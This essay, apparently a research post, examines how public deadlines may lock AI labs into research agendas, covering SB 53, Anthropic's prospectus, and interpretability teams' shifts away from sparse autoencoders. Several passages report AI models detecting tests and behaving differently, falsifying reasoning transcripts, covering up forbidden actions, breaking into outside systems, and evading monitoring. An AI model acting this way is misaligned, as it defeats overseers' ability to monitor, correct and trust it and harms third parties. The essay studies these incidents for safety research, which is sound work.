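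The 2028 goal could cause a more dangerous lock-in than a safety goal would, because a famous deadline may make OpenAI more reluctant to stop if the risks keep growing. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when OpenAI announced its intern, Pachocki published a warning about the growing dangers of faster AI progress and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI also wrote that it did not know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement.

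So far the deadline has not prevented interruptions. OpenAI halted some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and on 7 August it restricted work on its new Astra model because of possible cyber risks. In the following week, the compute assigned to models of Astra's class for one kind of training and experimentation fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. The switching cost of compute, part of S in the earlier model, therefore seems low inside a lab. Reassigning people with specialised skills may take much longer.

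### What California's SB 53 requires

A public goal can also create legal risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is something like the Roadmap's log, but it covers a developer's whole safety framework and is required by law.

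The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so the maximum penalty for one violation would equal about eight minutes of revenue. The embarrassment of losing such a case would probably matter more to a leading lab than the penalty.

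SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety for the framework. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, much as political leaders avoid audience costs by keeping their threats vague. Anthropic keeps its scaling policy separate from its legal compliance documents, and its summary of voluntary commitments lists a "Frontier Compliance Framework" beside the scaling policy.

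Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for being the first company to create a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy. He said this framework had no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended both the framework and the rewrite of the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. His defence has some merit, because a company that faced a penalty for every missed research goal would set very easy ones. But under this arrangement, Anthropic's more ambitious goals are mostly outside the part of the law that requires developers to keep their commitments.

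SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic could probably miss a Roadmap goal without breaking this rule, but it would be much more likely to break it if it knowingly reported an unfinished safety goal as complete.

### Safety goals in Anthropic's share offering

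Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October 2026. Companies use such filings to tell investors about risks, partly to protect themselves against later claims that they gave no warning. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). The company had promised in its original scaling policy to pause in that situation.

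Anthropic also warned in the filing that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A week earlier, the company had retired its only dated goal for making those measurements more thorough.

Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded outside evaluators on its own, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He thought the company was understating the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In the passages that he, Nolan and the Associated Press highlight, Anthropic presents safety largely as a business risk and does not promise investors that it will reach particular research goals.

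Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Shareholders in a listed company can sue over materially misleading statements, though American courts often treat vague aspirations as too general to support a case. A false report of success in the Roadmap is therefore, again, riskier than a missed target, and the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer cautious entries, like the one in which Anthropic wrote "we believe we broadly achieved" the moonshot goal.

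## Two interpretability teams that changed course, 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into features people may be able to name. Anthropic had a public goal for 2027 that depended on interpretability, while DeepMind's team does not seem to have had a dated public target. In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Agenda lock-in is one possible explanation for why Anthropic's change came later.

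### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

By early 2025, DeepMind's researchers had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders without knowing how good the autoencoders were, because they had no list of a model's real concepts to check the features against. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results of a more practical test. They reasoned that if autoencoders would ever help with a task as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already be competitive on some easier task.

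They chose the task of recognising when a user is asking for something harmful. The usual tool for this is a linear probe. At each stage of its calculation, a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Researchers find the weights and the constant b by training on labelled examples, and a high score means the prompt is probably harmful. Smith and colleagues compared this probe with probes that used only a few of an autoencoder's features instead of the raw numbers. They expected these sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

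The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, checked them on 1,014 similar ones, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful requests used jailbreaks, two of which appeared only in the final set. The researchers also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request, so that a probe that only reacted to alarming words would get them wrong.

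The researchers measured the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature did much worse and could not separate even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could handle the familiar prompts but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

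The autoencoders were evidently losing information. A linear probe scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts when the researchers trained it on an autoencoder's copy of the model's activity instead of the original. It would rank about 49 in 1,000 pairs of prompts in the wrong order, compared with about one for the probe trained on the original activity.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, because only the harmless examples included questions. The researchers removed this flaw, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could reveal such flaws about as well.

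Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They gave autoencoder research lower priority because other groups had also reported poor results, including in attempts to remove knowledge from models and steer model behaviour. They kept autoencoders as one tool among many and said they might return to the research if someone solved its main problems. They also suspected the field had invested too much in the technique.

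### DeepMind's pragmatic vision

On 1 December 2025, the team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team said that over the past year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of very advanced AI. It now tests its progress on a "proxy task", which it can measure on current models and expects to be a good guide to a larger aim. For example, if the aim is to stop future models from noticing that they are in a test, the proxy task might be to stop a current model from noticing.

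They wished they had studied autoencoders this way. For much of 2024 they had tried to make autoencoders copy a model's activity more accurately with fewer features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the essay appeared, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of that year because it was unclear whether better scores made the technique more useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) showed how misleading such scores can be. On artificial data whose true features the researchers knew, three of four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation but found only 7–9% of the features.

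The team learned more once it asked what autoencoders could do. Nanda said they were good at suggesting explanations for behaviour that nobody understood, but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. That fits the March results, in which an autoencoder helped find an unexpected flaw in the data but was poor at detecting harmful requests.

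The team also had better things to study as models became more capable. Its main example came from Anthropic, whose alignment tests had found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. A team led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's internal activity on prompts about being in a test with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user. When Lindsey's team subtracted the difference from the model's activity during the tests, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The method did not require an autoencoder or a map of the network.

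Nanda had been pessimistic about complete understanding for some time. Introducing their July 2025 interview, Wiblin wrote that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Nanda and colleagues were more cautious in the December essay. They thought near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach, but could not rule out that it would work with enough time and investment. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes them as writing that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models that act on their own and reason at length.

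When the team's researchers follow their curiosity, they also aim to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything they can confirm on an objective task. If they have not, they try another approach or problem. This rule should make escalation of commitment less likely, because the researchers agree when to reconsider before they have much work to defend.

Some readers of the essay thought the change was overdue. One longtime critic thanked Nanda for writing it, since "most people pivot quietly", and partly blamed the field's persistence on "genius worship" of Chris Olah, the Anthropic cofounder who pioneered much of the research. If this critic is right, admiration for one scientist can help keep a field on the same agenda even when no lab has publicly committed to it. Another reader feared that the team had become too practical. This reader argued that nobody could have predicted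 how Newton's or Darwin's theories would change the world, so researchers who insist on a plan with practical benefits within ten years may never make the most important discoveries.

Neither of DeepMind's decisions seems to have required the team to break a public promise. Smith and colleagues justified theirs by the experimental results, and no one at the company seems to have set a date for interpretability as Amodei had at Anthropic. Changing course probably hurt the team's reputation slightly, because the team had released its own collection of autoencoders for other researchers to use and then had to tell them that the technique was unlikely to transform the field.

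### Anthropic's new priorities

Lindsey (2026) announced Anthropic's change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that the team had historically pursued mainly a long-term agenda "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms" of models, by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts work together. This had proved difficult. Over the previous year, the team had given more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was also studying the basic science of how models think and apply their training to new situations.

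One reason was that developers may become less able to rely on a model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers check it for signs of trouble. This check is less useful if a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

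Lindsey also wanted to explain incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber attacks on real people and systems, or had tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find the cause, investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

The investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, shows how hard that can be. Henry reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's internal activity. The written reasoning was still useful, since according to OpenAI, the monitoring it later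 used would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Tools that turn internal activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made from two copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of a piece of internal activity, and the second reconstructs the activity from that description alone. Training aims to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, which rewards the first copy for putting useful information into the text. Researchers can read these descriptions directly, whereas they have to interpret a sparse autoencoder's features.

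This training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true. A plausible but false description could mislead an investigator, and DeepMind's experience with autoencoders shows that accurate reconstruction proves little by itself. The tool's results in audits are better evidence. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to find cases in which the model recognised that it was in a test but did not say so, and supported these findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Those with the tool beat the baselines and could succeed without the model's training data. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing experiment, the successful teams also had the training data, so it was unclear how much interpretability contributed.

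Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists words for the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the list should include "Texas". A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output would change if each part of the internal activity changed slightly. The original lens averages many Jacobians equally, so a few noisy ones can spoil the result. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activity, calculated a Jacobian for each group, and trained the lens to ignore the groups that gave poor readings. The improved lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

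Lindsey reported that tools for translating activity into text had become the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models. He acknowledged that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Like DeepMind, Anthropic changed its priorities without ruling out further work on sparse autoencoders. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented a new variety in *Circuits Updates*, developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and called autoencoders a valuable tool.

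### The dispute over Goodfire's neurons

A lab is locked in only if the evidence favours leaving its agenda, and in late 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether it did. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between Nanda's pragmatic approach and the ambitious one defended by the researcher Leo Gao, which seeks to understand neural networks fully from the bottom up.

In October, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire gave proponents of ambitious interpretability new hope. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misunderstood why single neurons seemed so hard to interpret. The usual explanation was superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which sparse autoencoders are largely meant to undo. Cammarata thinks most neurons never had this problem, so researchers can study them directly.

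Cammarata rejected some of his own earlier evidence. In 2019, he and Olah had found an image model in which a car signal seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the model was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it. He also retrained the old image model with a more modern architecture, without making it larger or changing its data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version.

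In the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately. He estimated that about 90% of these sides had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated study he had started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think it had unrelated jobs. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity a researcher counts and on what qualifies as one job.

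The choice of test data could also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work, including a companion study in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But testingthewaters asked which texts the company had used, and suggested trying nonsense, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. These tests matter for safety because models may be most dangerous in situations unlike those researchers have studied.

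Other researchers were less impressed, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the research interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

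Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a researcher may know what almost every neuron responds to without knowing how millions of neurons together produce a decision.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme soon supported part of Cammarata's case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published ten days before Lindsey's update, found that single neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still, as the trained detector had in DeepMind's experiment. But neurons need no labels, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models, a task where nobody knows in advance what to label.

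OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

The negative results of 2025 are therefore stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders than against the aim of understanding models in full. If Cammarata is right, autoencoders disappointed partly because they were built to solve a problem that networks mostly do not have, and DeepMind may have given up on full understanding too early. If his critics are right, DeepMind gave up on it at about the right time. Anthropic's leaders could reasonably have been unsure who was right throughout 2025 and 2026, so pursuing full understanding for longer does not show that they ignored the evidence.

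### How much the 2027 goal explains

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dated public goal for interpretability | Apparently none | Detect most model problems by 2027 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Lower priority from March 2025 | Fellows still developing them in June 2026 |
| Wider change announced | 1 December 2025 | 3 December 2026 |
| When the work changed | Over the year before | Over the year before |
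| New emphasis | Measurable tasks related to safety | Monitoring, explaining incidents, and basic science |

The dates fit the lock-in explanation. Amodei had publicly endorsed Anthropic's goal in April 2025 and urged other researchers to join the field, and the press had recast the goal in headlines as a promise to understand AI. If Anthropic had given up on full understanding that autumn, many people would have seen it as a retreat.

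Lindsey's statement that priorities had been shifting for a year does not fully resolve this, because DeepMind's essay also described a year of change. Anthropic's shift therefore still began about a year after DeepMind's. But the two announcements are a poor guide to what the researchers were doing. Lindsey's team had carried out the Sonnet 4.5 study before DeepMind cited it as an example of the pragmatic approach. Anthropic was evidently doing practical safety work alongside its long-term agenda in 2025, so the real gap was probably shorter than the dates suggest.

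The teams also had different results. Smith and colleagues mention that Anthropic's researchers had found autoencoders slightly better than linear probes at detecting the misuse of biology. Anthropic's autoencoders had also helped auditors find a hidden objective in the 2025 experiment. Because the autoencoders seemed to be working, Anthropic's team had a good reason to keep using them for longer.

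Anthropic's team is probably larger, too. Its paper on natural language autoencoders has 20 authors and DeepMind's essay has eight, though author lists are only a rough guide. A larger team has more half-finished work to abandon, which raises the ordinary switching cost, S, whether or not it has a public goal. Such a team can also try several approaches at once and may feel less pressure to choose between them.

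The strongest evidence for lock-in would be an account from inside Anthropic of researchers who wanted to change course but met resistance because of the 2027 goal. Karnofsky gave such an account about the scaling policy, but nobody seems to have published one about interpretability. Anthropic also let its researchers publish results unfavourable to its preferred tools. Kantamneni, who published similar results in 2025, became a lead author of one of the company's most important interpretability papers in 2026.

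The wording of the goal probably made the change easier. Amodei had promised a result from interpretability without specifying sparse autoencoders or circuits, so Anthropic could replace features with written descriptions and still pursue the same goal. It would have had much more to explain if it had decided that questioning a model from the outside worked better, as it often did in AuditBench.

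In the earlier model, a lab changes course only when the gain exceeds S + R. Suppose S is 4 for any change, while R is 1 for adopting a new technique within interpretability and 8 for leaving interpretability. Anthropic would then adopt a new technique for any gain above 5, but would leave interpretability only for a gain above 12. If it had publicly promised results from sparse autoencoders in particular, even changing technique might have required a gain above 12.

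Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that their new approach was broader than mechanistic interpretability and that they did not much care whether the team kept its name. The team can now work on safety problems that do not involve looking inside a model. Lindsey's team has stayed closer to its original field. This is what one would expect from lock-in, but there is also a good scientific reason for it, since looking inside a model becomes more valuable as the model's written reasoning becomes less informative.

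### The goal in December 2026

When Lindsey's update appeared, Anthropic had either four weeks or almost thirteen months left to meet its goal, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. Lindsey introduced the new priorities without mentioning the goal. His horizon of 6 to 18 months runs from June 2027 to June 2028, so only some of the new research could come early enough to help Anthropic meet the later deadline.

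The new work is closer to the goal than the old agenda was. Monitoring a model and investigating its misbehaviour are direct ways to detect problems, whereas fully explaining its mechanisms would have been a slow and uncertain way to do so. The goal may have encouraged the change, although Lindsey attributed it to the needs of current safety work and did not cite a deadline as a reason.

Anthropic does not seem to have met the goal by early December under any strict reading. Tools that could "reliably detect most model problems" would be a natural choice for a primary line of defence, and Lindsey said Anthropic's were not ready for that. They can sometimes reveal what a model's answers conceal, as they did with Opus 4.6, but that is a much more modest achievement. The company could still choose an easier test and declare success, because the goal is loosely worded. In October it had also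 retired its only dated alignment goal, which left the Roadmap without an obvious place to report progress.

The shorter horizon could make it harder to build the "MRI for AI" that Amodei expected by 2035, because a reliable scan of very advanced models may depend on basic research that takes longer than 18 months. Lindsey's team still does some of that research, but it now competes with urgent work on models that Anthropic has already released.
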